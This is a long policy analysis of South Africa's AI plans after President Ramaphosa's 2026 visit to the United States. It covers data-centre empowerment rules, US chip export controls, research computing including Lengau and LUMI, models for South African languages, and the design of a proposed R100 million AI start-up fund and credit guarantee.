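Black economic empowerment is a set of policies meant to reverse apartheid's exclusion of black South Africans from the economy. Companies receive scores for black ownership and management, training, buying from black-owned suppliers, and community spending. A private data centre does not need a particular score to open. But government bodies consider scores when awarding contracts, and private companies improve their own scores by buying from suppliers that score well. A foreign operator with a poor score would therefore lose local customers, though not foreign ones.

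Ownership is the difficult part for multinationals, because companies such as Microsoft and Amazon do not sell shares in their local subsidiaries. The rules let them earn the ownership points through "equity equivalents", which are approved spending on areas such as training and small businesses. This spending must equal either 25% of the value of their South African operations or 4% of their local revenue each year, which would be R160 million a year for a company with local revenue of R4 billion. Microsoft and Amazon both have such programmes.

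The rules are stricter for companies that need an individual telecommunications licence, which may include data centre operators that run their own networks. Historically disadvantaged groups must hold 30% of the local licensee. In December 2025, after a long dispute over Elon Musk's satellite internet service, Starlink, Malatsi directed the communications regulator to recognise equity equivalents for these licences too. ANC politicians accused him of weakening empowerment. The plan's drafters will have to avoid promising investors terms the coalition has not agreed on.

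Local purchasing rules may cause more trouble during construction. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) described delays and disputes on projects whose contracts required local equipment that contractors said they could not find. Ramaphosa hopes that data centres will create demand for South African transformers, switchgear and cooling systems. That is more likely if the government first checks what local factories can make.

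### American chips and Chinese customers

An exporter of AI computing will almost certainly need chips from Nvidia or another American company, and the United States controls who may use them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries, including South Africa, could buy. The Trump administration dropped it that May, just before the limits were due to apply.

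A new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026, while Ramaphosa was visiting Google. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The United States already restricted sales of these chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent them in other countries. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

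Chinese developers need a lot of computing and cannot freely buy the best chips for use at home, so they would have been natural customers for a new exporter. A South African centre that wants to serve them on a large scale now needs American permission, which it might not get. One that serves only African or European companies can carry on, but it will have to know who its customers are, who owns them and whether they resell computing. Banks and chip suppliers will probably ask for proof before they commit money or equipment.

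This is awkward for South Africa, whose largest trading partner is China and whose relations with the United States are still fragile. It could buy Chinese chips instead, and the Chinese company Huawei already sells cloud services from Johannesburg. But Huawei's best AI chips are less capable and in short supply, and the American government warned in May 2025 that using them anywhere could break its export rules. A plan that relies on exports should state which customers South Africa hopes to serve, because that affects which chips the country can get.

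### The critics and the government's reply

Civil rights groups want South Africa to stop building data centres until someone has investigated how much water, land and electricity they use. The South African Human Rights Commission, a state watchdog, asked for public comment in May and received more than 250 submissions, Magome and Gumede report. Many of the objections concern the Equinix centre in Cape Town, which nearly ran out of water in 2018.

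The critics are largely right about jobs. About 1,500 people were building the Abilene site in early 2025, but the plans then were for only about 100 full-time jobs once it opened. Ramaphosa himself has said that data centres alone will not deliver the employment South Africa needs. Malatsi replies that they support a wider digital economy "in which jobs are ultimately created".

The companies' estimates of that wider effect are hard to use. Google says its Johannesburg centres could support 315,000 jobs and add R1.7 trillion to gross economic output by 2030. An Amazon article in Engineering News (2026) estimates that the company's investments will contribute R80 billion to South Africa's GDP by 2029. The companies measure different things, but a twentyfold difference between similar businesses is a reason not to put either figure in a government plan.

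The government has a better answer on electricity, at least for now. Eskom told Reuters there was "no pressure on the grid", and an association of internet providers said data centres were not causing shortages or higher tariffs. While there is a surplus, a large new customer can help others by sharing the fixed costs of power stations and lines. This would change if Eskom had to build new capacity mainly for data centres and spread the cost across all its customers. The plan could prevent that by requiring operators to pay for their own connections and commit to buying a minimum amount of power.

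Objections to foreign ownership are harder to answer. Most of the large operators are American, including Teraco, which belongs to Digital Realty. Their profits can leave the country, and American courts can order an American company to hand over data it controls abroad. Ramaphosa has said the state is investing in its own cloud infrastructure for this reason. That may protect sensitive government records, but it would not give South Africans a larger share of export earnings.

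The critics are most persuasive on secrecy. Pitso Tsibolane, an information systems lecturer at the University of Cape Town, told Magome and Gumede that operators do not have to disclose how much water, electricity and land they will use, and that clear rules do not deter serious investors. When Daily Maverick asked Eskom and several municipalities how much electricity data centres consume, they refused, saying either that they had no such figures or that the data protection act prohibited disclosure. The second reason has some legal basis, because the act, unusually, protects information about companies as well as people. But the government could ask operators to consent to disclosure. Ramaphosa wants to offer investors faster approvals, and the plan could give these only to operators that agree to publish their electricity and water use every year.

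## Third priority: South African research, models and access to computing

Ramaphosa wants South Africa to build its own AI capabilities and widen access to advanced technologies. "We want to be part of the developers of artificial intelligence," he said at his closing briefing in California, SAnews reported. He did not specify what South Africans should develop, so he could have meant anything from a ChatGPT competitor to an app that runs on ChatGPT.

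He was a little more specific at Palo Alto Networks on 20 November. According to SAnews' *President Ramaphosa emphasises data sovereignty, cybersecurity in AI partnerships* (2026), he said South Africans should improve existing technologies and train models to respond to the country's needs. That sounds more like adapting other developers' models than competing with the largest AI companies, and South Africa can afford only the former.

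### Four ways to be a developer

| Option | Rough cost of computing | What South Africans would control |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | Billions of US dollars a year | The whole model |
| Adapt an open model | A few thousand dollars per attempt | Their own copy, but not how the original learned |
| Train a small model for local languages | A few hundred dollars | The whole model |
| Build a product on a foreign model | About US$40,000 a year for a service like SARS's assistant | The product only |

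A frontier model is one of the most capable in the world at a given time. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about US$5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. South Africa's science department has around R10 billion (US$600 million) a year for everything from astronomy to vaccines. The Chinese company DeepSeek said the final training run of a strong 2024 model cost only US$5.6 million, but that figure excluded salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips.

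The developer of an open model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone can download a copy and train it further. The computing for this is surprisingly cheap. Suppose a team wanted to adapt a model with 70 billion parameters using MzansiText, a collection of text in 11 South African languages that Lombard, Mawere and colleagues (2026), in *MzansiText and MzansiLM*, compiled at the University of Cape Town:

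1. The collection has 3.8 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. One pass through the text therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 3.8 billion, or about 1.6 × 10²¹ calculations.
3. An Nvidia H100 chip manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, so the job needs about 1,100 chip-hours.
4. At US$3 an hour, that costs about US$3,300, or R55,000.

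Ten attempts would still cost less than employing one experienced engineer for a year. Training a small model from scratch costs even less. Lombard and colleagues trained theirs on four chips in about 27 hours, which would cost roughly US$200 at commercial rates. Skilled people and good text are the scarce resources for both options.

Companies and departments can also pay to use a foreign model and build a product around it. SARS's assistant, Ask Lwazi, handles about 3 million interactions a year. If each took 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, the bill would be about US$40,000 a year at common 2025 prices for a strong commercial model (US$3 per million input tokens and US$15 per million output tokens). The same service in isiZulu would cost more, because commercial models tend to split words in African languages into more tokens than English words.

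### Research centres and the national supercomputer

Public funding for AI research is modest. iAfrica reports that the science department supports a platform for research on digital capabilities and the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research, a network across nine universities. The platform received R98.5 million in 2025/26, almost the same amount as the planned start-up fund. Universities also have their own institutes, including one at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) led by Benjamin Rosman, who chairs the panel reviewing the AI policy.

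The Centre for High Performance Computing in Cape Town runs the national supercomputer, Lengau. Sithole (2026), of the state research council that operates the centre, puts its speed at 1.029 petaflops, or about a million billion calculations a second. It was the world's 121st fastest supercomputer in June 2016. Over a recent six-month period, 269 research programmes used it. South African academics accounted for about two-thirds of the use and other African countries for much of the rest. Most of the applications Sithole describes are in chemistry, materials and engineering.

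Lengau was not designed for language models. The centre has a separate group of 30 Nvidia V100 chips for AI, which it installed in 2018, but chemists also want to use them. Together the chips have less than one terabyte of memory, which is too little to fully retrain a 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers can use methods that adjust only a small part of a model, but they still have to queue for the chips.

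The centre's ageing equipment has also become a security problem. Between May and June 2026, attackers broke into its Lengau supercomputer and used it to mine cryptocurrency, according to w.media's *Crypto-mining attack hits Lengau supercomputer as South Africa readies upgrade* (2026). Blade Nzimande, the science minister, told MPs that some components were ageing or no longer had full support from their makers. A replacement of about four petaflops has arrived. Its first phase was due by the end of November 2026 and the rest by March 2027. The national computing, network and data services together have R292 million for 2026/27, which must cover staff and operations as well as the new machine.

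The upgrade may not be enough. A parliamentary committee that visited in August found that the centre had reached its maximum capacity and could not accommodate future growth (Parliament of South Africa, 2026). Parliament also called Lengau's computing power "world-class", a generous description of a ten-year-old machine.

Researchers could also get computing power from a university initiative and private companies. The University of Cape Town (UCT) is setting up an AI computing initiative because demand for its existing cluster exceeds capacity. ITWeb lists African languages, climate modelling and disease forecasting among the planned uses. *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work* (Moyo, 2026) describes a private South African cloud with more than 400 Nvidia B300 chips, three generations newer than the national centre's V100s. If the plan set aside R10 million for researchers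 to rent such chips at US$5 an hour, they would get about 120,000 chip-hours, enough to run the adaptation above more than 100 times. Renting could start within weeks, while a new public machine would take years.

### Finland's LUMI supercomputer

In October 2026 Finland offered to help South African researchers use LUMI, one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers. *A Finnish supercomputer could help close South Africa's AI computing gap* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that the offer came as the research council warned of that gap. The two countries had not signed anything by 1 November, according to *Finland Offers South African Researchers a Route to Lumi Supercomputer* (Whitehead, 2026).

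LUMI runs at more than 550 petaflops, so 1% of its time would provide more computing power than South Africa's whole new machine. But half of LUMI's time belongs to the European Union's supercomputing body and half to a group of ten European countries, according to the University of Tartu, whose researchers use LUMI. South Africans would have to get access through one of those shares.

South African researchers would most likely get access to LUMI through a joint project with a Finnish university. The Research Council of Finland has awarded a total of €6.4 million to 12 international projects for 2026–2028 that use LUMI and other European computers. Most of the foreign partners are American, British, Japanese or Canadian. This route would suit a team with a well-defined project and a Finnish colleague, but it would not help a start-up or a lecturer who needed a few hours of computing at short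 notice.

Buying a share would be expensive. Europe plans a successor to LUMI, called LUMI-AI, for the second half of 2027, with ten times LUMI's AI capacity. Norway is contributing €20.4 million, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer*, and gets just over 3% of the machine, according to Digi.no's *Norge betaler 220 millioner for tre prosent av finsk superdatamaskin*. Norway's contribution equals roughly R380 million, more than South Africa's budget this year for all its national research computing. It is also unclear whether a country outside Europe could buy a share.

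Finland's experience may be as useful to South Africa as the LUMI supercomputer itself. Finnish has fewer than six million speakers and limited text for training. Data Center Dynamics describes how researchers used LUMI to build good Finnish models by combining that text with much larger amounts of English. South African researchers face the same problem with even less text.

### Models for South African languages

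Only 8.7% of South Africans speak English at home. In 2024, the Johannesburg company Lelapa AI released InkubaLM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters that covers isiZulu, isiXhosa, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. Its makers reported that it matched or beat a Meta Llama model 20 times its size on two tests. But when Lombard and colleagues ran one of these tests in isiXhosa, InkubaLM and a similar Llama model both scored about 34%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing.

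Lombard and colleagues' own model, MzansiLM, covers all 11 official written languages. (The twelfth official language is South African Sign Language.) It has 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and its training text is very uneven:

| Language | Home speakers (millions) | Training tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| isiZulu | 14.6 | 320.2 |
| isiXhosa | 9.8 | 152.2 |
| Afrikaans | 6.4 | 2,475.9 |
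| Sepedi | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| English | 5.2 | 741.0 |
| Setswana | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| Sesotho | 4.7 | 97.6 |
| Xitsonga | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| siSwati | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Tshivenda | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| isiNdebele | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Afrikaans and Sepedi have similar numbers of speakers, but the collection has 370 times as much Afrikaans text. The researchers tried limiting Afrikaans and English to a quarter of the text each. The resulting model did worse, so they went back to the uneven mixture.

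They then compared MzansiLM with other models. AfroXLMR-large, which has 550 million parameters, is an open Facebook model that an international team trained further on African languages. The scores are out of 100:

| Task | MzansiLM | Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | AfroXLMR-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting isiXhosa news by topic | 78.5 | 68.4 | 97.3 |
| Finding names in isiXhosa text | 48.4 | 8.2 | 89.9 |
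| Finding names in isiZulu text | 26.1 | 10.1 | 90.6 |
| Recognising what a user wants, in isiXhosa | 1.0 | 34.3 | 96.9 |

MzansiLM beats Llama, a model 560 times its size, on three of the four tasks. But the comparison favours MzansiLM, because the researchers trained it on examples of each task and gave Llama only written prompts. AfroXLMR was also trained on the tasks and did far better. It can sort and label text but cannot write it. A department could therefore use it to direct isiXhosa messages to the right office, but would need another model to answer them.

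When trained to turn simple facts into isiXhosa sentences, MzansiLM came closer to human-written versions than Aya, a model about 100 times larger. But it fails at tasks that require reasoning, and got fewer than 3% of school-level maths problems in isiZulu right. Even Llama 3.1, a large general model, got only 27% right in isiZulu, compared with 87% in English.

Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024, and newer commercial models are probably much better. The paper on IrokoBench, the set of tests that includes those maths problems, found that the best open model tested scored less than two-thirds as well in African languages as OpenAI's GPT-4o, also from 2024. The government should test current models in all the official languages before it decides what to build. Lombard and colleagues did not test isiNdebele, Tshivenda or Xitsonga, which together have more than five million home speakers, because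 the available tests were too patchy.

### What sovereignty could mean

Ramaphosa used the word "sovereignty" repeatedly in California, sometimes about data and sometimes about AI as a whole. The term can refer to where data is stored, who owns the computers, who controls the model or which country's law applies, and a system can meet one of these standards without meeting the other three.

The government's 2024 policy on data and cloud computing already requires data that concerns national security to be stored on infrastructure inside the country. Other data can go abroad under conditions in the data protection act. American companies can easily meet a storage requirement with their local data centres.

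The government is less consistent about ownership. The parliamentary committee wants investment in public computing to reduce reliance on foreign cloud services, while Ramaphosa, in his second priority, invites foreign companies to build more data centres. The two aims are compatible if the state keeps its most sensitive records on its own machines and leaves the rest of the market open.

Ramaphosa asked most clearly for control of the model. He told Palo Alto Networks that South Africa wanted to absorb the capability but also to "own it and utilise it for our purposes". A useful test of control is whether a hospital could keep using its AI system if the supplier raised the price, changed the model or left the country. A hospital running an open model on its own servers could. Bruce Byrd, Palo Alto Networks' general counsel, offered to help train models that "run within your borders". That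 would pass the test only if the contract gave South Africa a copy of the finished model and the right to change it.

SAnews reported no specific request from Ramaphosa about which law should apply. Control over which law applies may be the hardest to secure, because American courts have authority over American suppliers. Contracts can require a supplier to challenge foreign demands for data, and encryption helps if only the South African customer holds the key, but neither fully solves the problem.

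A South African model trained on LUMI would be under South African control, but the training would take place on European computers under European law. This would be fine for public text in isiZulu but wrong for patient records. The action plan would be clearer if it stated which kind of sovereignty each project needs. Software that gives farmers weather advice, for example, may not need any.

### South Africans abroad

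The United Nations estimated that about 915,000 people born in South Africa lived abroad in 2020, including roughly 117,000 in the United States. The figures do not show how many work in AI, but American companies can attract AI researchers because they pay several times what a South African university can and have far more computing power.

South Africa trains capable people. Sithole reports that more than 700 students have taken part in the national centre's supercomputing competition, and its teams won the international final in Germany four times between 2013 and 2019. Ramaphosa now wants more exchanges. *SA looks to turn AI research into business opportunities* (Moyo, 2026) lists student exchanges and joint research with American universities among the aims of the visit, and *South Africa and China Plan AI Talent Centre* (Whitehead, 2026) reports preparations for a centre to build skills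 with Chinese institutions. Exchanges are valuable, but some of the best students will stay abroad unless they have a laboratory or company to come back to.

Ramaphosa wants a facility through which South Africans in the American technology industry can help from abroad, but he gave no budget, host or starting date for it. It is easy to list emigrants who are willing to help, but harder to give them something to do. An earlier attempt, the South African Network of Skills Abroad, began in 1998 and signed up more than 2,000 people but later faded.

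The Deep Learning Indaba is a better example. Shakir Mohamed, a Wits graduate who became a research director at Google DeepMind in London, helped found this yearly AI summer school for Africans, which first met in Johannesburg in 2017. Rosman and Vukosi Marivate, another member of the AI policy panel, also helped found it. The government's facility could similarly ask emigrants for specific help, such as co-supervising a doctoral student at a local university or spending two days checking a supplier's claims before a department signs a contract.

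### Building or buying

The best argument for local models is that foreign companies have little commercial reason to serve a million isiNdebele speakers well. A small model can also run on an ordinary clinic computer without an internet connection, so patients' information can stay in the clinic. People who have trained a model are also better at judging the models that vendors offer them.

The case for buying is also strong. Foreign models already write, reason and program far better than any South African model, and they improve every few months. A team could spend two years building an isiXhosa assistant, only to find that a new general model does the job better for a few cents per conversation. A department that needs software to summarise English reports should buy it.

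Adapting open models is probably the best use of public money between these two. AfroXLMR's results show how much a model can gain from further training on African text, and the computing is affordable. The main drawback is dependence on companies that may stop publishing their models, although they cannot take back copies already downloaded. Several of the strongest open models are Chinese, so officials would also have to check them for political bias and security flaws.

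All of these approaches need more text, and the state has plenty. Parliament keeps records of speeches in many official languages, the education department has schoolbooks, and the public broadcaster has decades of radio in languages that barely appear online. Publicly funded text is already useful. Lombard and colleagues' filters kept 73% of the words in a government-backed collection but only 3.5% of those in one taken from the web. Releasing more text would require agreement from copyright holders and money for transcription. The new text would help South African researchers at once, and foreign companies could use it to improve their models' isiNdebele.

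## The R100 million start-up fund and the credit guarantee

By early December 2026, the only contribution to the start-up fund with a publicly reported amount was R25 million from Andile Ngcaba, and it depended on state lenders joining him. The other R75 million had no named source. The government had not said how much it would contribute or how large the accompanying credit guarantee would be.

### Ngcaba's offer and Ramaphosa's announcement

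Ngcaba made his offer on 18 November, at the president's lunch with small businesses in San Jose. According to SAnews' *Business leaders propose R100m fund to accelerate SA’s AI ambitions* (2026), he told Ramaphosa "I will put 25% into a R100 million start-up fund" if development finance institutions would "come along with us". These institutions are mostly state-owned lenders and investors that fund economic development. He proposed that the president launch the fund in the State of the Nation Address. The money would help start-ups pay for computing, and the backers could increase it "depending on consumption", which sounds like a budget for renting AI chips, topped up as start-ups use them.

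At the same lunch, Nomso Kana, a nuclear scientist who runs a telecommunications business, asked instead for a larger budget for the small business department. She wanted entrepreneurs to be able to get "bridge capital", money that keeps a company going until its next investment or income arrives.

Two days later, Ramaphosa announced a venture capital fund, which would buy stakes in young companies, and a credit guarantee fund, which would cover part of lenders' losses. Both would serve the wider technology industry as well as AI. Start-ups can spend venture capital on salaries or marketing as well as chips, so its purpose was broader than that of Ngcaba's fund. Ngcaba wanted companies and state lenders to pay, whereas Ramaphosa spoke of "the fund that we are going to set up" and said the government would seek to match entrepreneurs' commitments.

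Published versions of his remarks differ on whose idea the fund was. SAnews quotes him as saying "We've come up with the idea", while Scrolla.Africa has him crediting entrepreneurs "that have come up with an idea". Ngcaba's offer two days earlier makes it more plausible that the idea came from entrepreneurs.

Some headlines made the R100 million fund sound like a presidential spending pledge. The title of Patel (2026), *Ramaphosa announces R100m AI fund to back South African startups*, opens with the president and omits the entrepreneurs. Whitehead (2026), in *Ramaphosa Backs Planned R100m AI Startup Fund After Silicon Valley Visit*, more carefully described entrepreneurs' plans that the president had backed.

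| Possible source | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ngcaba | R25 million | Offered, if development finance institutions join |
| Government | Not stated | Would seek to match entrepreneurs' commitments |
| Development finance institutions | Not stated | No reported commitment |
| Other companies | Not stated | Ramaphosa says he will invite them |

If the government matched private money rand for rand, each side would have to contribute R50 million, and Ngcaba's offer would cover half of the private share. If no other private funder contributed, the fund would have R50 million under the same matching.

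### Getting public money into the fund

One route is the national Budget. The small business department would ask the Treasury for the money, and the finance minister would include it in the Budget, probably on 24 February 2027. Parliament would then have until the end of July to pass the law that authorises the spending. Departments can spend some money from April, before the law passes, but only on services that Parliament funded the year before, so a new fund might get nothing until the middle of 2027.

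The government can afford the R50 million, which is roughly 0.002% of the more than R2 trillion it spends each year. The action plan is due too late to influence this Budget, but Ramaphosa could ask for the fund's money now instead of waiting for the rest of the plan. SAnews' *President gives government 90 days to develop national AI action plan* (2026) reports his order in detail but gives no budget for it.

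The department could also use money it already has. CWC Notes' *Can South Africa's SME policy deliver on its promises?*, published by the University of Cape Town's business school, reports that the government set aside more than R2.5 billion in 2026 to support over 180,000 small firms. Moving 2% of that to AI start-ups would provide R50 million quickly, but other small businesses would get less, and calling it new money would be misleading.

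The route Ngcaba proposed is probably faster. The Industrial Development Corporation, a state-owned investor, gets most of its money from its existing investments and borrowing. Its board could approve a contribution without a new vote in Parliament, perhaps in time for the president's address.

Guarantees need separate controls because they may cost the state a great deal later, even if they cost nothing today. The state company Khula Credit Guarantee already guarantees loans to small firms. The finance minister has agreed that it may continue to do so, on condition that it remains a licensed insurer, reports to the Treasury every quarter and improves its internal controls so that its financial statements are accurate (National Treasury, 2026, Government Gazette notice). The small business minister must also keep supporting Khula's capital needs. Adding a product for technology start-ups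 to Khula would be much quicker than creating a new guarantor with its own capital and licence.

Two other guarantees could cause confusion, but neither would help a software company borrow money to rent chips. CWC Notes reports R1 billion in guarantees for 2026 to help small firms invest in solar power. The government is also creating a Credit Guarantee Vehicle, which the World Bank's *South Africa's Credit Guarantee Vehicle* (2026) describes as a way to attract private money into infrastructure. It will have US$350 million from the World Bank and R2 billion from the Treasury, according to Creamer Media's *World Bank confirms $350m funding for South Africa's credit guarantee vehicle* (2026).

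### How a venture capital fund works

Suppose the fund invests in a company that makes software for clinics:

1. Investors promise money to the fund and appoint a manager to choose companies.
2. The manager pays R5 million for new shares that make up 20% of the company, which values the whole company at R25 million.
3. The company spends the R5 million on staff, computing and sales. It makes no repayments.
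4. If a larger firm buys the company for R200 million seven years later, the fund's 20% is worth R40 million. It would be worth less if the company had issued more shares in the meantime. If the company fails, the fund loses its R5 million.
5. The fund pays the proceeds to its investors, after the manager takes a share of any profit, often 20%.

Funds commonly run for about ten years, and managers often charge 2% a year. On R100 million, that could come to R20 million over the fund's life, leaving R80 million to invest.

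In start-up investing, the returns from a few successes have to cover the losses on the failures. Technology investor Stafford Masie wrote in an open letter to Malatsi, published by TechCentral, that he had backed five South African AI start-ups. He sold his stake in two at a good price, and the other three failed. A public fund should not count on matching two successes in five.

The computing budget that Ngcaba described would work differently, because once a start-up has used its chip-hours, the money is spent and the fund owns nothing it can sell. But a fund could give start-ups computing in exchange for shares. That would still serve Ngcaba's purpose and give the investors some chance of getting their money back.

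### How a credit guarantee works

Khula covers between 50% and 90% of a loan, according to the GPFI (2025), the G20's partnership for financial inclusion. Suppose a guarantor agrees to bear 70% of a bank's loss on a loan to a start-up:

1. The bank lends R2 million, and the guarantor receives a fee for taking on part of the risk.
2. The start-up repays R500,000 and then closes, still owing R1.5 million.
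3. The bank sells the start-up's equipment and collects its unpaid invoices, which brings in R200,000. Ignoring interest, its loss is R1.3 million.
4. The guarantor pays the bank 70% of the loss, or R910,000. The bank bears the remaining R390,000.

The bank's share of the loss gives it a reason to check borrowers carefully. If the guarantee covered 90%, the bank would lose only R130,000 and might lend carelessly. With 50% cover, it would lose R650,000 and might refuse the loan.

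A guarantee can support loans worth much more than the guarantee itself. If one loan in ten failed, as in the example, R10 million would cover the guarantor's losses on about R220 million of loans, before counting fees. If three in ten failed, it would cover losses on only about R73 million. The failure rate among young technology companies is likely to be high, so the government should estimate it before deciding how much to guarantee.

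The guarantee would suit only some start-ups. A company with a signed hospital contract, for example, could borrow to pay for computing and repay the loan when the hospital pays. But start-ups with no customers need an investor, because they cannot make monthly repayments, however much of the bank's risk the state takes.

### What R100 million would buy

On 9 November the rand traded at about 16.4 to 16.5 to the dollar (The Rio Times, *South African Rand Steady Near 16.5*, 2026). It briefly reached 17 on the day before Ngcaba's offer (Diarra, *Rand Briefly Hits 17 per Dollar*, 2026). By 6 December it had lost about 6% since 4 November (The Rio Times, *Rand Falls 6% in a Month After Local Vote*, 2026). That implies a rate of roughly R17.40, at which R100 million is about US$5.7 million. Suppliers usually price chips in dollars, so the fund, which did not yet exist, would be able to rent about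 US$350,000 less chip capacity than before the fall.

Chip rental prices vary by chip, supplier and contract length. At an assumed US$5 an hour for a recent Nvidia chip, R100 million would buy about 1.15 million chip-hours, enough to run 131 chips for a year. That is about a third of the private South African AI cloud that Moyo described. Split among 50 start-ups, it would give each two or three chips. They could adapt open models and serve their early customers, but they could not train anything close to a frontier model.

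The fund could invest in only a small number of companies. In Shore Africa's *South Africa’s richest woman Magda Wierzycka launches AI startup fund* (2026), Wierzycka, the founder of the investment company Sygnia, complained about investors who put in US$500,000 "and suddenly they own the company". At US$500,000 each, R100 million would pay for 11 investments, or nine after R20 million in fees. Even at Masie's success rate, about four would succeed.

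### Other funds and the wider market

Investors put US$213 million of venture capital into South African AI in 2021, according to the International Science Council (2025). South African start-ups of all kinds raised nearly US$350 million that year, up from US$50 million in 2015, according to the AI Now Institute's *Reflections on South Africa's AI Industrial Policy*. Venture investment was high worldwide in 2021. By one industry count, South African start-ups raised roughly US$400 million in 2024. The proposed fund would equal about 1.4% of that amount.

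Despite this small percentage, the fund could still matter to founders who have only a prototype. Much of the money that start-ups raise goes to established companies in a few large deals, so ten investments of about R8 million each would be noticeable among early-stage start-ups.

Nigeria announced an AI fund in 2024 worth N100 million, or about US$60,000. Nairametrics collected complaints about it from people in the industry, one of whom asked what research anyone could do with US$60,000, even if a single start-up got all of it. South Africa's fund would be more than 90 times as large.

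India, which Ngcaba gave as his example, approved about US$1.25 billion for a five-year national AI programme in 2024. That is more than 200 times the South African proposal, and about ten times as much per person. South Africa may find India's method easier to copy than its budget. In India, private cloud companies supply the chips, and the government pays up to 40% of the bill for approved start-ups and researchers. If South Africa paid 40% and start-ups paid the rest, R100 million would support about 2.9 million chip-hours, compared with 1.15 million if the government paid the full price. Start-ups would also have a reason not to waste chip-hours, but those with no money could not take part.

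### The record of earlier funds

Ramaphosa has launched a much larger start-up fund before. TechGist Africa described the SA SME Fund, which backs small and medium-sized enterprises, as worth R1.4 billion, including pledges from South African businesses. R725 million had been committed by the time of his launch speech. If the new fund is meant to be a first step towards a venture capital industry, its designers should start by finding out which of the older fund's investments worked.

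Khula is the natural precedent for the guarantee. The OECD reports that Khula's guarantees rose from about R449 million in 2022/23 to R1.39 billion in 2024/25 and supported finance for more than 2,900 small firms. Its parent agency, Sedfa, lent nearly R2 billion directly between 2022 and 2024. These figures show that the state can get money to small firms, but they don't cover how many firms repaid it or survived.

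The OECD also mentions an innovation grant of R102 million, about the same size as the proposed fund, that was shared by more than 470 start-ups. They received an average of about R217,000 each, less than a third of the cost of renting one chip for a year at US$5 an hour. Dividing the AI fund among as many start-ups would satisfy more applicants, but each could buy very little computing.

Under South Africa's largest guarantee scheme, the government offered to guarantee up to R200 billion of bank loans to businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic, but banks lent only about R18 billion. Many firms did not want more debt while their income was uncertain, and banks still turned down applicants they thought could not repay. A guarantee for AI start-ups could easily face the same problems.

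State lenders also lose more money than banks. In its 2025 results, the Industrial Development Corporation reported an impairment ratio of about 31%, according to Codera's *IDC Impairments and non-performing loans*. This is the share of its lending that it had written down for expected losses. The figure for the banking system was about 5%. Some of that gap is deliberate, because development lenders are meant to take risks that banks won't. But 31% is high enough that it is fair to question the corporation's lending decisions.

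Sedfa depends heavily on the Budget. National Treasury figures for 2025/26 show receipts of R3.15 billion against an approved R3.99 billion, and two-thirds of the receipts came from transfers. If Sedfa also takes on AI start-ups, it will probably need more public money each year, because repayments and fees are unlikely to cover the cost.

### Objections and replies

The obvious objection is that the fund is too small. According to the OECD, South Africa's small firms need about R350 billion more finance than they can get. R100 million is 0.03% of that. The fund is also much smaller than the proposed Transformation Fund for black-owned businesses, which Ramaphosa supports. BusinessTech's *What Ramaphosa thinks about plan to give black businesses R55 million* (2026) puts that fund at R100 billion over five years, so it would pay out R100 million in less than two days.

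Ramaphosa did say the fund would "start off" at R100 million, and starting small is sensible for a government with little experience of AI investment. The comparison with the R350 billion gap is also a little unfair, because most of the firms counted in that gap are shops, workshops and other businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

A stronger objection is that South Africa may not need another fund. The OECD says the funding gap does not come from a lack of capital, and CWC Notes reports that 315 funders already offer 605 products. Much of this funding does not suit the businesses that apply. About 85% of applications come from businesses with a turnover below R1 million, which credit law treats as consumers. Lenders usually want collateral and a steady income.

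Wierzycka argues that AI start-ups have a different problem. When she announced Sygnia's own AI start-up fund in February, she said that "what we are missing is the structured capital" behind local talent (Billionaires.Africa, 2026). The two views are compatible, since there may be plenty of loans for established businesses but too few investors for companies with no revenue. The government's fund would be much more useful if it served those companies than if it offered another ordinary loan.

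Private investors could also provide far more money than the state. Sygnia manages about R461 billion, mostly clients' savings, and 0.1% of that would be more than four times the proposed fund. Wierzycka has called for pension funds to put some of their assets into start-ups. Savers would bear any losses, so the share should be small, but such a rule change could raise more than Ramaphosa is likely to find in the Budget.

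Scrolla.Africa noted that 8.6 million South Africans were unemployed and that the government had not estimated how many jobs the fund would create. Ten start-ups with 20 employees each would employ 200 people. The fund is an industrial policy experiment, and the government should not present it as a jobs programme.

People will also argue about who chooses the companies. In April, a critic of the draft AI policy told Business Report (2026) that five to ten of the country's top AI experts should set the criteria for a fund for local innovators. These experts would understand the technology, but in a field this small they would know many of the applicants, and their skill as researchers would not necessarily make them good investors.

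Ngcaba could face conflicts of interest, because companies his firms have backed might apply for the fund's money or sell computing to its start-ups. The fund could keep him out of decisions in which he has an interest and buy computing through open bids.

Matching private investment may be the best way to choose which start-ups to fund. Israel's US$100 million Yozma programme, launched by the government in 1993, put most of its money into ten venture funds alongside private investors. The private investors chose the companies, risked their own money and could buy out the state's share cheaply if a fund did well. Israel already had strong engineers and close ties to American investors, so South Africa should not expect the same result. But the method fits Ramaphosa's promise to match entrepreneurs' commitments, and Sygnia's fund could be an early partner.

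The Transformation Fund has also drawn criticism over oversight. One critic quoted by Daily Investor said it could become a "bottomless pit" for taxpayers' money. The AI fund could avoid some of that suspicion by publishing every investment, including the failures. Its managers would need political protection, because MPs may treat each failure as waste. Ramaphosa could help by saying at the launch that he expects more than half the companies to fail.

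## Fourth priority: cybersecurity, jobs and legal safeguards

Ramaphosa's fourth priority is to prepare South Africa for the risks of AI. Mzekandaba reports that he wants stronger cybersecurity, regulation and retraining, and wants to make sure that AI does not deepen inequality or exclude vulnerable communities. Cabinet left this priority out of its own list. A week later, malicious software disrupted container terminals around the country.

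### Attacks on public bodies

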